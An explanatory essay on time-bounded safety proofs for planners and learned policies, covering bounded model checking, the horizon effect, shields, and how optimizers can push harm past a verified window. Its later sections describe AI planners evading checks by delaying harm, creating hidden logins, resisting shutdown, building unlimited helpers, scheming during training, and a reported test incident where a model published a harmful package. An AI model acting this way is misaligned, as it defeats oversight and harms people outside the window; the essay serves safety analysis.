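# Time-bounded safety guarantees and harms that come after the verified window

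## What a time-bounded safety guarantee says

A time-bounded safety guarantee is a proof that a controlled system will stay out of a set of forbidden states for a fixed period, which may be a number of control steps, one run of a task or one term of deployment. Engineers prove such guarantees for circuits, for driving and flight controllers and, increasingly, for behaviour learned by neural networks. The period is called the verified window, and its length is the horizon, H. The proof does not cover anything after the window, so a system can meet its guarantee and still end the window in a state that makes an accident unavoidable.

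### The basic terms

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019), a paper on the exact analysis of neural networks, contains an example small enough to show all the parts of such a proof. A neural network drives a motor at the base of an upright pendulum to keep the pendulum from falling.

The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment, here the pendulum's position and angular velocity. The *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, here the network, which takes in the two numbers and outputs an angular acceleration. The *world model* is the mathematical description of how actions change the world, here a simple formula that calculates the state one step later from the present state and the chosen acceleration. The *safety specification* is the formal statement of which states or histories are acceptable. For the pendulum, both numbers must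 stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and every state outside those limits belongs to the *unsafe set*. The proof also needs a set of allowed starting states, and in the paper, both numbers start between −0.35 and 0.35.

The *planner* is the AI system that chooses the actions or plans being checked. Unlike a policy, a *plan* is a finite list of actions and doesn't specify what to do after the last one.

### The bounded and the unbounded claim

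Write X₀ for the allowed starts, U for the unsafe set and sₜ for the state at step t. The bounded claim is:

> For every start s₀ in X₀, every allowed disturbance and every step t from 0 to H, sₜ is not in U.

The unbounded claim is:

> For every start s₀ in X₀, every allowed disturbance and every step t ≥ 0, sₜ is not in U.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the second form for a robot that must never collide, in surroundings so predictable that disturbances can be left out. The unbounded claim implies the bounded one for any H, but the reverse holds only with a further argument about what happens after H.

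A guarantee depends on what "every start" and "every allowed disturbance" cover as much as on its horizon. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which four verification tools were used on 12 systems with neural-network controllers. One system advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, and the disturbance is the pilot's response, which may be any of several accelerations. The tool CORA checked ten one-second steps for four starting rates of descent. It proved two of the four cases safe assuming the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but only one assuming the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The controller and the window were the same in both runs. On another benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, CORA's proof covers starting ranges only 40 per cent as wide as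 those the benchmark prescribes.

All 12 benchmarks have a fixed time window, ranging from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The most familiar is a neural cruise controller. One car is safely following another when the front car suddenly slows down. The tools check whether, for the next 5 seconds (50 controller steps), the gap stays at or above a fixed distance plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the following car's current speed. This is stricter than only requiring that the cars don't collide. CORA proves it in about three seconds of computing, but the proof does not cover any driving after the 5-second window.

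Verifiers keep windows short largely because long ones are hard to verify. Their tools usually over-estimate the set of states the system could have reached, and the excess grows with each step. In the 40-second spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's over-estimate grew sharply over time and the tool returned no verdict. Marzari and colleagues report the same growth for a standard method of this kind.

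Many results called policy verification cover an even shorter period. According to the survey, the most mature tools check a single decision, such as whether the network ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead and sensor noise is bounded. Such a check involves no world model. A policy can pass it in every state examined and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors compound. Only three of the methods in the survey's main comparison work over many steps.

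### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking, a technique from chip design, made bounded claims routine. Model checking automatically searches the states that a finite system can reach, but large designs have more states than a computer's memory can hold. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) proposed looking only for failures that occur within a limited number of steps. Their method turns "the system reaches an unsafe state within k steps" into one logical formula and passes it to a solver.

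The engineer first writes two conditions: I(s), which is true when s is an allowed start, and T(s, s′), which is true when the system can move from s to s′ in one step. Unrolling the system k steps means copying T once for each step and joining the copies end to end. For a safety specification the formula is then:

> I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (U(s₀) ∨ U(s₁) ∨ … ∨ U(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and U(s) is true when s is unsafe. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values making a formula true, either finds such values or proves that none exist. Any values it finds give every state in a sequence that includes an unsafe state. If none exist, the engineer raises k and runs the solver again.

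*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), a later survey of the method, gives a small example in which two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Two bits describe the state, one for each process, with 1 meaning "using the resource". The system starts at 00 and can move to 01 or 10 and back. The survey then adds a faulty transition from 10 to 11. With a bound of k = 2 steps, the solver returns the sequence 00, 10, 11, which ends with both processes using the resource. With k = 1, the faulty system would have passed, since no single step leads from 00 to 11.

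"No counterexample up to k" means that the solver has covered every run of up to k steps from every allowed start, including those that no tester would think of, whereas testing samples only some runs. The result applies only to the system as the engineer described it. If T leaves out something that the real system can do, the solver will not find failures that depend on it. According to the 2003 survey, nobody can know whether a specification fully captures what its writer meant.

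Even with a perfect model and specification, a guarantee up to step k does not cover step k + 1. Biere and colleagues note in their first paper that if a property holds along a path from s₀ to sₖ, and the path does not loop back on itself, the property "might not hold" at the next state. For one of their test circuits, they wanted to prove that every request for a shared resource eventually gets an answer. They had no bound on how long a counterexample might be, so they could show only that none exists at the lengths they tried, 5 and 10. Every finite system has a depth, called the completeness threshold, at which the bounded result becomes a full proof, but it is often too large to check or too hard to compute.

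Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, warn that bounded proofs "can easily convey a false sense of correctness". Their examples bound the size of a program's input rather than its running time. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, treats the two limits together, since a bounded check of software commonly has both. A fault may appear only with a larger input or a longer run, so a judge should look for both limits.

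Methods for checking circuits carry over to learned policies with little change. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a tool that makes k copies of the network, links them through the world model and has a solver check the property at each copy, with k rising from 1. The pendulum paper gets the same kind of result by computing the set of all states the pendulum can occupy after one step and testing whether that set overlaps the unsafe set. It then uses that set to compute the possible states after two steps, and repeats the process up to a chosen K.

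### Episodes and deployment periods

Researchers usually train learned policies in episodes, which are runs of limited length after which the simulator resets to a starting state. When they verify the policy, the length of an episode is the natural choice for H. Some verification methods work only if the user sets a bound on the length of a run. One such method, described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), treats both the network and the simulator as black boxes and searches for violations. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) builds the horizon into training. Its method combines a worst-case proof over a finite number of steps with safety constraints that hold only on average in trials. It also trains several policies for different starting states, because this lengthens the horizon over which the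 proof succeeds.

A limited deployment has the same form. If an operator approves a planner for 30 days based on a proof about those 30 days, the operator has a bounded claim with H equal to the number of steps in 30 days, whatever name the claim is given in the approval document.

A simulator resets at the end of each episode and erases whatever state the policy left behind, but a deployment has no reset. If a guarantee covers 30 days, then on day 31 the machinery is still running, the contracts the planner signed still bind, and the people in charge inherit the state of day 30. A proof technique that ignores what happens after the period ends is therefore harmless in a simulator but may not be in a deployment.

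### A car and a wall

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², and it cannot steer. The state is the car's distance from the wall and its speed, and the world model is the equations of motion. The unsafe set contains every state in which the car touches the wall while moving. A verifier checks each plan over a window of H = 2 seconds.

The planner proposes to hold the speed for 2 seconds. After t seconds, the distance left is 50 − 20t metres, so it falls from 50 to 10 metres during the window and never reaches zero. The verifier correctly passes the plan because the bounded claim is true.

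A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, here 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. After half a second, the car has exactly 40 m left. This is the *point of no return*, after which no available action can prevent the harm. A crash is certain for the remaining 1.5 seconds of the window, yet every state during that time satisfies the specification.

At 2 seconds the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. If the driver now brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10) = √300, or about 17 m/s. Braking delays the crash from 2.50 seconds to about 2.54.

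If the car instead brakes fully from the start, then after 2 seconds it is 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and needs only 10 m to stop. This plan passes the same check, so a judge can't tell the two plans apart from the verdict. The difference is entirely in the end state, which the specification classes as safe in both cases because neither car has touched the wall.

The example doesn't depend on bad intent or an error in the model. It also shows why extending the claim past H takes more than increasing H. The plan ends at 2 seconds, so an unbounded claim about it has no definite meaning until someone specifies who or what drives the car after that.

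### Questions for a judge

Someone who has to accept or reject a time-bounded guarantee needs answers to the following questions, and the later ones build on the earlier.

1. By what routes can harm that begins inside the window arrive after it?
2. Does the planner have a reason to take those routes, or would it come upon them only by accident?
3. How long would the window have to be for such harm to show up inside it, and can the verifier afford that length?
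4. Could a proof for all time replace the window, for instance a barrier certificate, a function that fences the system off from the unsafe set?
5. If the window stays, does every plan have to end in a state from which a known policy can remain safe indefinitely?
6. Is a simpler, trusted controller ready to take over, and would it still have time to act?
7. Failing that, who could restore safety from the end state, by what means and how fast?
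8. How much of the end state can the check observe, and could the facts that matter lie in the rest?
9. When operators extend the guarantee for another window, what ensures that a safe way to continue, or to stop, still exists?
10. How do proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which would require a proof of safety against a world model before an AI system may act, deal with the time after their own horizons?

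## How harm can fall after the verified window

A plan that passes a time-bounded check causes no harm up to step H. To find out what it may cause later, a judge can examine the state in which the plan leaves the world at step H and look for four things:

- a commitment that nobody can undo in time,
- a stock that the plan has run down,
- an existing problem that the plan has only put off,
- anything that goes on acting without the planner.

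For each candidate, the judge should then write down the point of no return and two other times. The *time of notice* is the earliest moment when the people responsible could tell, with the instruments they have, that harm is coming. The *time of harm* is when the system enters the unsafe set.

The bounded claim rules out harm only during the window. If the point of no return falls inside the window, a new check at step H comes too late to prevent later harm, however good the check is. If it falls after the window, someone can still prevent the harm, but only if they notice the problem early enough. In the example of the car that holds its speed towards the wall, anyone who knows the stopping distance can see the problem at the start and has half a second to act.

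The point of no return also depends on which remedies the judge counts. In the car example, braking is the only remedy. If the wall were a gate that an attendant could open in one second, the point of no return would move from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, one second before the crash. Two analysts who agree on the physics can therefore disagree on this time if they count different remedies, so the written guarantee should list which remedies count.

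### Commitments that nobody can undo in time

Research on *shields*, which are components that check each action a learned policy proposes and replace it if it leads to an unsafe state, provides clear examples. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the limits of a bounded check with a robot that looks two squares ahead on a floor with two vats of acid. The robot can avoid one vat, but the other is at the end of a conveyor belt, and the robot can't see far enough ahead to tell where the belt leads. Once it steps onto the belt, it can no longer avoid the acid, although it hasn't reached it yet.

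The time between a cause and the harm it leads to varies greatly between tasks. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for old video games and tested learned players against them. They call a property shallow if, before any violation, a safe strategy still exists at some point in the last 10 frames. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player can still prevent this in the last frame by not firing. With a shield that simulated five steps ahead, both of the players they tested it on satisfied all the shallow properties.

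In Bowling, the unsafe event is a ball that misses every pin, and the throw that caused it happened hundreds of frames earlier. By the time the miss is within range of a five-step shield, no action can prevent it. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because with n available actions there are up to nᴴ sequences of H steps to try. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so five steps already allow about 1.9 million sequences.

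The same paper counts a policy as bounded safe if it picks an action that begins a safe path *whenever such a path exists*. If no safe path exists, every action qualifies, and the shield returns control to the original policy. A system past its point of no return can therefore satisfy the definition right up to the accident. A judge should watch for this definition because it doesn't guarantee that the system stays safe for H steps, so it doesn't exclude harm inside the window.

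### Depletion

A reservoir holds 100 units of water. During a 10-day window, 5 units flow in each day, and the planner may release from 0 to 15 units a day and sells what it releases. For the next 10 days nothing flows in, and a town needs 5 units a day. The safety specification for the window requires only that the reservoir not run dry before the window closes.

The plan with the highest sales releases 15 units every day. The stock falls by 10 a day and reaches zero at the end of day 10. The plan passes verification, but the town has no water on day 11.

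To find the point of no return, suppose that somebody stops all releases partway through:

| Releases stop after day | Stock then | Inflow still to come | Stock for the dry days | Shortfall against the 50 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Some shortage becomes unavoidable during day 7. Unlike the car's crash, the shortage can vary in severity. Each further day of full release leaves the town with three fewer days of water, so intervening is still worthwhile after some shortage has become unavoidable.

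When people notice the danger depends on what they know about the days after the window. Anyone can read the water level, but only someone who expects a dry spell would be alarmed by 30 units on day 7. If the operators get the forecast at the end of day 8, they can save at most 30 units, enough for six of the ten days.

If the plan must also end with at least 50 units, the planner can release 100 + 50 − 50 = 100 units in total, for example 10 a day, and the town gets through the dry spell. The requirement reduces sales by 50 units, the amount the town needs. It is a simple case of a terminal condition. Whoever sets it must know something about days 11 to 20, because the number 50 can't be derived from the model of the first 10 days.

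Planners of real reservoirs face the same difficulty. *Comparison Between Robust and Stochastic Optimisation for Long-term Reservoir Operations Under Uncertainty* (2018) describes a model meant to guarantee two years of supply. The guarantee holds in full only for the first time step of the solution, because every later step has less of the model's horizon ahead of it. The paper's remedy is to solve the two-year problem, keep only the first step, move the start forward by one step and solve again.

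Water is an easy stock to recognise because it has a gauge. A judge should look for other stocks that the plan draws on and the specification leaves out, such as battery charge, spare parts, the remaining life of a machine or money set aside for repairs.

### Delay and the horizon effect

A plan can also delay a harm that was already coming until after step H. The best-studied case is computer chess. A chess program cannot search every game to its end, so it stops at a fixed depth and scores the positions there. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term *horizon effect* for errors caused by the interaction between this cut-off and the scoring.

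His standard example, which he repeats in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), has a program that searches three half-moves: its own move, the reply and its next move. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. As ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* remarks, any human player can see immediately that the bishop is lost. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It tries retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn, and the score after the third half-move shows the bishop lost.
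2. It tries pushing a pawn of its own that attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. The search has reached its limit, and no capture wins the bishop at that moment, so the program scores it as saved for the price of a pawn.
3. On the next turn, the threat to the bishop is still there. The program looks for another diversion and finds one in giving up a rook for a black bishop.

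Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. The loss of the bishop was already unavoidable before the search began, and so before the window opened. The plan also loses the pawn and the rook. A verifier that only checks whether the bishop is lost within three half-moves would pass a sequence that makes the final position worse.

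The early remedy was *quiescence search*. Before scoring a position, the program follows any unstable lines, usually sequences of captures, until the position is quiet. *Game Tree Search*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the common rule of extending the depth limit to the end of an exchange. This prevents the crudest errors, such as taking a defended rook with the queen because the search stops before the opponent can recapture.

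The example program's quiescence search does not save the bishop, because it follows only captures and the move that traps the bishop is a quiet pawn advance. Some programs of the time also searched two half-moves beyond the line they had chosen. This exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but misses those that take two or more. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect adequately.

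His own first proposal was to apply the same rules in the quiescence search as in the main search. His second was to keep a description of every bad outcome the search finds and test for each one again before scoring a final position. The second proposal carries over well to safety checks. When a verifier rejects a plan because it leads to a burst pipe at step 40, the verifier can add the burst pipe to a list and check whether each later plan still leaves the same pipe about to burst at step H.

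Berliner also described the reverse error, in which a program seizes an advantage too early. In one of his positions, White can force a pawn through to become a queen, but only beyond the search limit. The program instead pushes the pawn at once, which allows Black to give up a knight for it. The program's score leaves out the gain that White could have had later. The reservoir planner sells its last 50 units for the same reason.

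### What stays behind

Operators can switch the planner off when the window closes, but its earlier actions can still have effects. A program it installed on another machine keeps running, and a successor system it trained or configured keeps its settings. A twelve-month contract signed at the start of a 30-day deployment remains binding for another eleven months. People also continue to act on what the planner told them. If it reported that somebody had inspected a relief valve, a maintenance crew may skip an inspection two months later.

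Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while the AI company was testing its Claude models on hacking exercises. The test environment was meant to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected, and during one exercise a model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems unrelated to the exercise before the registry's own security systems removed it.

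Deleting the test environment would not have undone what the package did on the 15 outside systems or invalidated the login details it collected from one company. Once the package was published, the testers could no longer control who installed it.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, but did not identify any of them until 24 July, a day after it began reviewing old test records. The models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected anything.

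The case only partly illustrates harm after the window, because the model used the stolen login details during the same run. The outside systems remained exposed after the run ended, and repair work was still going on at the end of July. These effects did not require a long-term scheme. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the model had wrongly been told in its prompt that there was no internet access.

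Lasting effects of this kind are hard to place on a timeline because the point of no return may be a single act, such as a signature or an upload, while the harm may come at any later date and more than once. A judge can start by listing every kind of lasting thing the planner can create, including accounts, scheduled jobs, messages, agreements and trained models. For each one, the judge should ask who would find it and who could remove it. If the world model has no variable for these things, the proof does not cover them even inside the window.

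### Why harm gathers just past the edge

Harm can occur after the window by accident, as with the robot on the belt. When an optimizer chooses the plan, the window can influence when the harm occurs.

Suppose the reservoir's outlet can release 20 units a day instead of 15. A planner that releases at full capacity drains the reservoir on day 7, then sells the inflow as it arrives, for a total of 150 units over the 10 days. The verifier rejects this plan because the reservoir runs dry inside the window. The planner then switches to 15 units a day, which sells the same 150 units but empties the reservoir at the end of day 10. The check delays the emptying by three days but saves no water for the town.

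*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the general pattern, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If an optimizer ranks plan X highest and its designers forbid X, the next-best plan is often the one most similar to X that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. In the article's example, an AI system has the goal of making people happy. When its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid a list of drugs, it starts to research a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so.

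According to the article, the pattern has three conditions. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or by some similar search. The domain must allow too many plans similar to the forbidden one for anyone to list them all. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they value, because otherwise they could ask for that directly.

When a check covers only the first H steps, it is very easy to find a harmful plan that passes, because a plan that fails can be reused with the harm moved to step H + 1. Whether the optimizer chooses that plan depends on how the payoff changes with the time of harm. If each step of delay lowers the payoff, the best plan that passes puts the harm at H + 1, the first step the check does not cover. If delay does not affect the payoff, harm at H + 1 and harm at H + 1,000 are equally good options for the optimizer. The harm then need not cluster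 just after the window, but nothing prevents it from falling there either.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with two states, A and B. The player starts in A, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to B earns 1 point, but the player then can't leave B and loses 1 point at every later step. If the game lasts T steps, the best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, so that the penalties would fall only after the game is over.

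They saw something similar in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When its input included the time remaining, the robot learned to leap forward at the very end, in what they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The robot was physically capable of hopping on without falling. With a training method that also counted the estimated value of continuing past the time limit, a robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

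People also time harmful behavior to begin after a test ends. Fortune (2016) cited a German newspaper report that the exhaust treatment in some Fiat Chrysler models switched off after 22 minutes, when emissions tests normally run for about 20. Fiat denied fitting illegal devices. Fortune also reported that Volkswagen's devices switched off one second after the 23-minute American test cycle.

In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises a goal subject to a few improvised exceptions, because such a design "looks totally doomed" anyway. This should not much reassure someone who relies on a bounded guarantee alone, because a specification that counts harm up to step H and ignores it afterwards is itself an exception of this sort. Combining it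 with a powerful optimizer produces the design he expected people to avoid.

The article recommends letting a system use only strategies that people have explicitly approved, instead of forbidding bad ones as they are discovered. Applied to time, this means specifying which end states are acceptable. The requirement to end with 50 units does this for the reservoir. It rejects both the plan that drains the reservoir on day 7 and the one that drains it on day 10, because it depends on how much is left at the end, not on when the reservoir ran out.

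## Judging whether the planner has a reason to use the gap

A planner can use the gap without having a *beyond-window goal*, which is a preference about events after the verified window, such as still running next month or controlling more money next year. The reservoir planner from the previous section has no such goal, yet it empties the reservoir because water left over on day 10 earns it no reward. A judge might not expect this, because many warnings about dangerous AI systems concern beyond-window goals.

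### Indifference and the cost test

Let u(p) be the value that the planner assigns to a plan p, and suppose that u depends only on events up to step H. The planner picks the plan with the highest u among those that pass the check. Harm after H has no effect on u, so it has no effect on the choice either. Suppose that plan a causes later harm, plan b is the best plan that doesn't, and both pass:

- If u(a) > u(b), the planner picks a over b, however great the harm.
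- If u(a) = u(b), the choice depends on how the planner happens to break ties.
- If u(a) < u(b), the planner picks b, even if the difference is tiny.

The judge therefore compares how well the harmful plan and the best harmless plan serve the planner's goals before H. If the harmful plan does at least as well, the planner may choose it even without any goal beyond the window. A planner that values only what happens within the window has no reason to choose a harmful plan that does worse, unless it misjudges how well that plan does.

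Suppose a planner runs a pumping station for 30 days, and its score is the number of hours pumped. Three of its plans pass the check:

| Plan | Hours pumped in the window | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Full maintenance | 700 | Nothing harmful |
| Skip the bearing service | 704 | The pump seizes on day 40 |
| Full maintenance, plus a hidden login to the control system | 698 | Somebody can run the station through the login after day 30 |

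A planner that values only its score skips the bearing service. It doesn't create the login either, because doing so would lose two hours of pumping and bring in nothing before day 30. A planner would create the login only if it valued control after day 30 more than two hours of pumping.

The judge needs different evidence about each of these two plans. Proof that the planner has no long-term aims would be good evidence against the hidden login, but would not make the skipped service less likely. A planner that cared whether the pump worked on day 40 would service the bearing. Goals that extend past the window can therefore prevent later harm or cause it, depending on what they are.

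The test is harder to apply to a learned planner, because nobody wrote down its u. A small disadvantage also deters only a precise optimizer. If the planner's estimates are off by ten hours, they can't reliably distinguish 698 hours from 700. Finally, the judge has to find the best harmless plan for the comparison, and may miss it.

### An agent in a sealed room

A designer could try to ensure that the planner gains nothing from what happens outside the window. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent designed this way, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). *Myopic* means that the agent picks its actions only for the reward of the current episode.

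The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then it has all the reward it will get for that episode, so gaining power outside the room is useless to it.

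A planner deployed in the world, like the reservoir planner, can profit from actions that cause harm after its window, because it earns money by acting on the outside world during the window. The sealed room removes that source of gain.

The agent's answers aren't guaranteed to be good for anyone after the episode. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give a *convincing* solution, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They don't regard this as a dangerous failure, because people who discover a faulty answer can question the agent again with a better understanding of the problem. That holds if they discover the fault before anyone relies on the answer. If an operator leaves the room with a convincing but faulty bridge design, the agent still gets its full reward, and the bridge may collapse years later.

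The agent must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and it has to learn this from experience. It might instead hypothesize that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the agent's experience as well as the true one.

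The proposed remedy is to make the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking the outside world during the episode takes extra memory, which a model that tracks only the room can avoid by leaving the outside world frozen until the episode is over. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by a factor β less than 1. According to the theorem, the probability that the agent plans only with harmless models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

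The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, but this supports the assumption only in a general way. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and a later account, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the episodes before that point. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

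### The shutdown timer

Another approach gives the planner a positive reason to stop on time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, list it among the candidate ways to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown and credit it to the researcher David Dalrymple. His *shutdown timer* makes the reward depend on the clock. For H steps the agent earns its ordinary task reward, which lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b at each step. At the next step it earns:

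> 0 if it has shut down, and −C × H × (b − a) if it has not

Any two policies can differ in total task reward by at most H × (b − a). The designer chooses C to be greater than 1, so the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by staying on.

An optimal agent then shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that some policy is certain to shut down in time. It pays no penalty, so it earns at least H × a.
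2. A policy that shuts down with probability p earns at most H × b − (1 − p) × C × H × (b − a).
3. If p is less than 1 − 1/C, then (1 − p) × C is greater than 1, so this total is less than H × b − H × (b − a), which equals H × a.
4. Such a policy earns less than the one in step 1, so it isn't optimal.

With 100 steps, task rewards between 0 and 1, and C = 20, the penalty is 2,000, and the agent shuts down with probability at least 95 per cent. Raising C to 1,000 raises that minimum to 99.9 per cent.

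Rewards that change with the clock don't make the agent inconsistent. The value of a history is the value of its first part plus the value of the rest, counted from the time the rest begins, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan halfway through. It also has no reason to tamper with its clock, because it judges tampering by its present reward function, which includes the penalty for running late. In training, the agent needs the current time as an input, much as the one-legged robot of Pardo and colleagues did.

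The proof covers only optimal policies, and it needs a test of shutdown that the agent can't satisfy by a trick. Step 1 also assumes that some policy is certain to shut down. Real machines can fail, so suppose that the most reliable policy shuts down with probability q. The same comparison then guarantees shutdown with probability at least q − 1/C. But if C is large, the penalty might make it worth building a second machine to watch over the first, even if that raised the probability of shutdown only slightly. The second machine would still be running after H.

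An agent with a ten-minute task still has reason to resist being turned off at minute three, because it would lose seven minutes of reward. Suppose securing itself against interruption would take two of its ten minutes. If it earns reward at a steady rate, this is worthwhile when it expects to lose more than 20 per cent of its reward to interruptions. But if seizing control of a large system would take a day, the agent would gain nothing by starting, since its task ends after ten minutes.

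Thornley and colleagues think a timer helps but doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

Even a perfect timer does nothing about the state the agent leaves behind, because the reward at the last step depends only on whether the agent is off. A pumping planner that skips the bearing service and shuts down on day 30 gets its full score, even though the pump seizes on day 40. The timer removes one plan that extends beyond the window, staying on, by penalizing it within the period the agent values, but it doesn't change the agent's incentives for any other later harm.

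### How later effects can pay inside the window

Some effects that seem to matter only after H can benefit the planner before H. A judge who applies the cost test should look for these earlier benefits before concluding that the planner gains nothing from a plan.

**Trade.** People and systems that plan further ahead than the planner may give it something now in exchange for something later. With a loan, for example, the planner gets the money on day 5 and the debt falls due on day 60. A robot with ten minutes to fold laundry could in principle build a lasting machine that gathers resources, and promise those resources to somebody in exchange for help with the folding now. The other party needn't plan far ahead either. In a chain of agents whose short windows overlap, each can buy from the one before and sell to the one after, so the chain can carry out a long-term project that none of its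 members values. A judge should therefore ask whom the planner can deal with and what it can promise them.

If designers reward a planner for imitating humans, they also reward the long-term moves humans make, such as saving money, building alliances and protecting their positions. The planner earns its reward when it copies a move, even if the move only brings benefits years later. A planner with a ten-minute horizon can therefore act as if it were planning as far ahead as the people it imitates.

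**Doubt about the time.** A planner that is certain the window has closed has nothing to gain by continuing to work. If it sees a one per cent chance that a slow clock has left the window open, it can still expect one per cent of the usual gain, which may be enough to keep it working if it has no other use for its effort. A planner with a shutdown timer can also doubt whether it has shut down, and so may want to keep some control over the world to complete the shutdown.

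**Successors.** The timer penalises the agent for running late, but it doesn't penalise a helper that the agent builds. If a helper would speed up the task inside the window, the planner gains by building one and has no reason to give it a time limit. An unlimited helper takes no more work to build than a limited one, and may take less, so the planner's indifference offers no protection.

A designer can discourage some of these side effects by penalizing the planner for every agreement that outlasts the window, or for every program still running when the window ends. The penalty works only on effects that somebody can detect before H.

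### Where a beyond-window goal could come from

All of this assumes that the planner values what its designers reward. Training selects a policy that scores well, but the policy may score well because it pursues some other goal that happened to produce the same actions. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, examines how such a goal could come to extend past the end of an episode.

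He describes two routes. In the first, the long-term goal forms before the system understands that it is in training. A system that learns to value accurate accounts, for example, has no particular reason to value them only until the end of the episode, since most goals have no built-in time limit. In the second, training selects for the long-term goal. A system that understands the training process and has a goal for some later time has a reason to score well now, so that its developers keep it and don't alter its goals. Training then reinforces the goal along with the high score.

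Training also discourages a planner from giving up reward now for a later benefit, because a system that does so scores worse than one that doesn't. Developers can also offer it such trades on purpose and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith's personal estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25 per cent, given ordinary training methods and a goal-directed system sophisticated enough to scheme.

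Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) give a formal result on the same question. They assume that training fixes the system's behaviour only in the situations it visited, and that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. The system then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go on. If it discounts the future only slightly, one can turn any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours going on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the system can keep returning. More such states allow more swaps, so the share of reward functions that favour shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

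The time after H fits this description well, because a system trained in episodes of H steps never sees it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that trained systems pick up general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never met one. His objection is convincing against a calculation that assumes training has no bearing on unvisited situations, but it doesn't show that a planner's goals stop at H. If what a system learns carries over to new situations, its goals, good or bad, probably carry over to day 31.

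Selection across episodes can also produce the effect without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for this. At each step, a learner chooses between an action that gives a higher reward now and one that raises the reward at the next step. The learner's discount factor is zero, so it should ignore the next step and always take the higher reward now.

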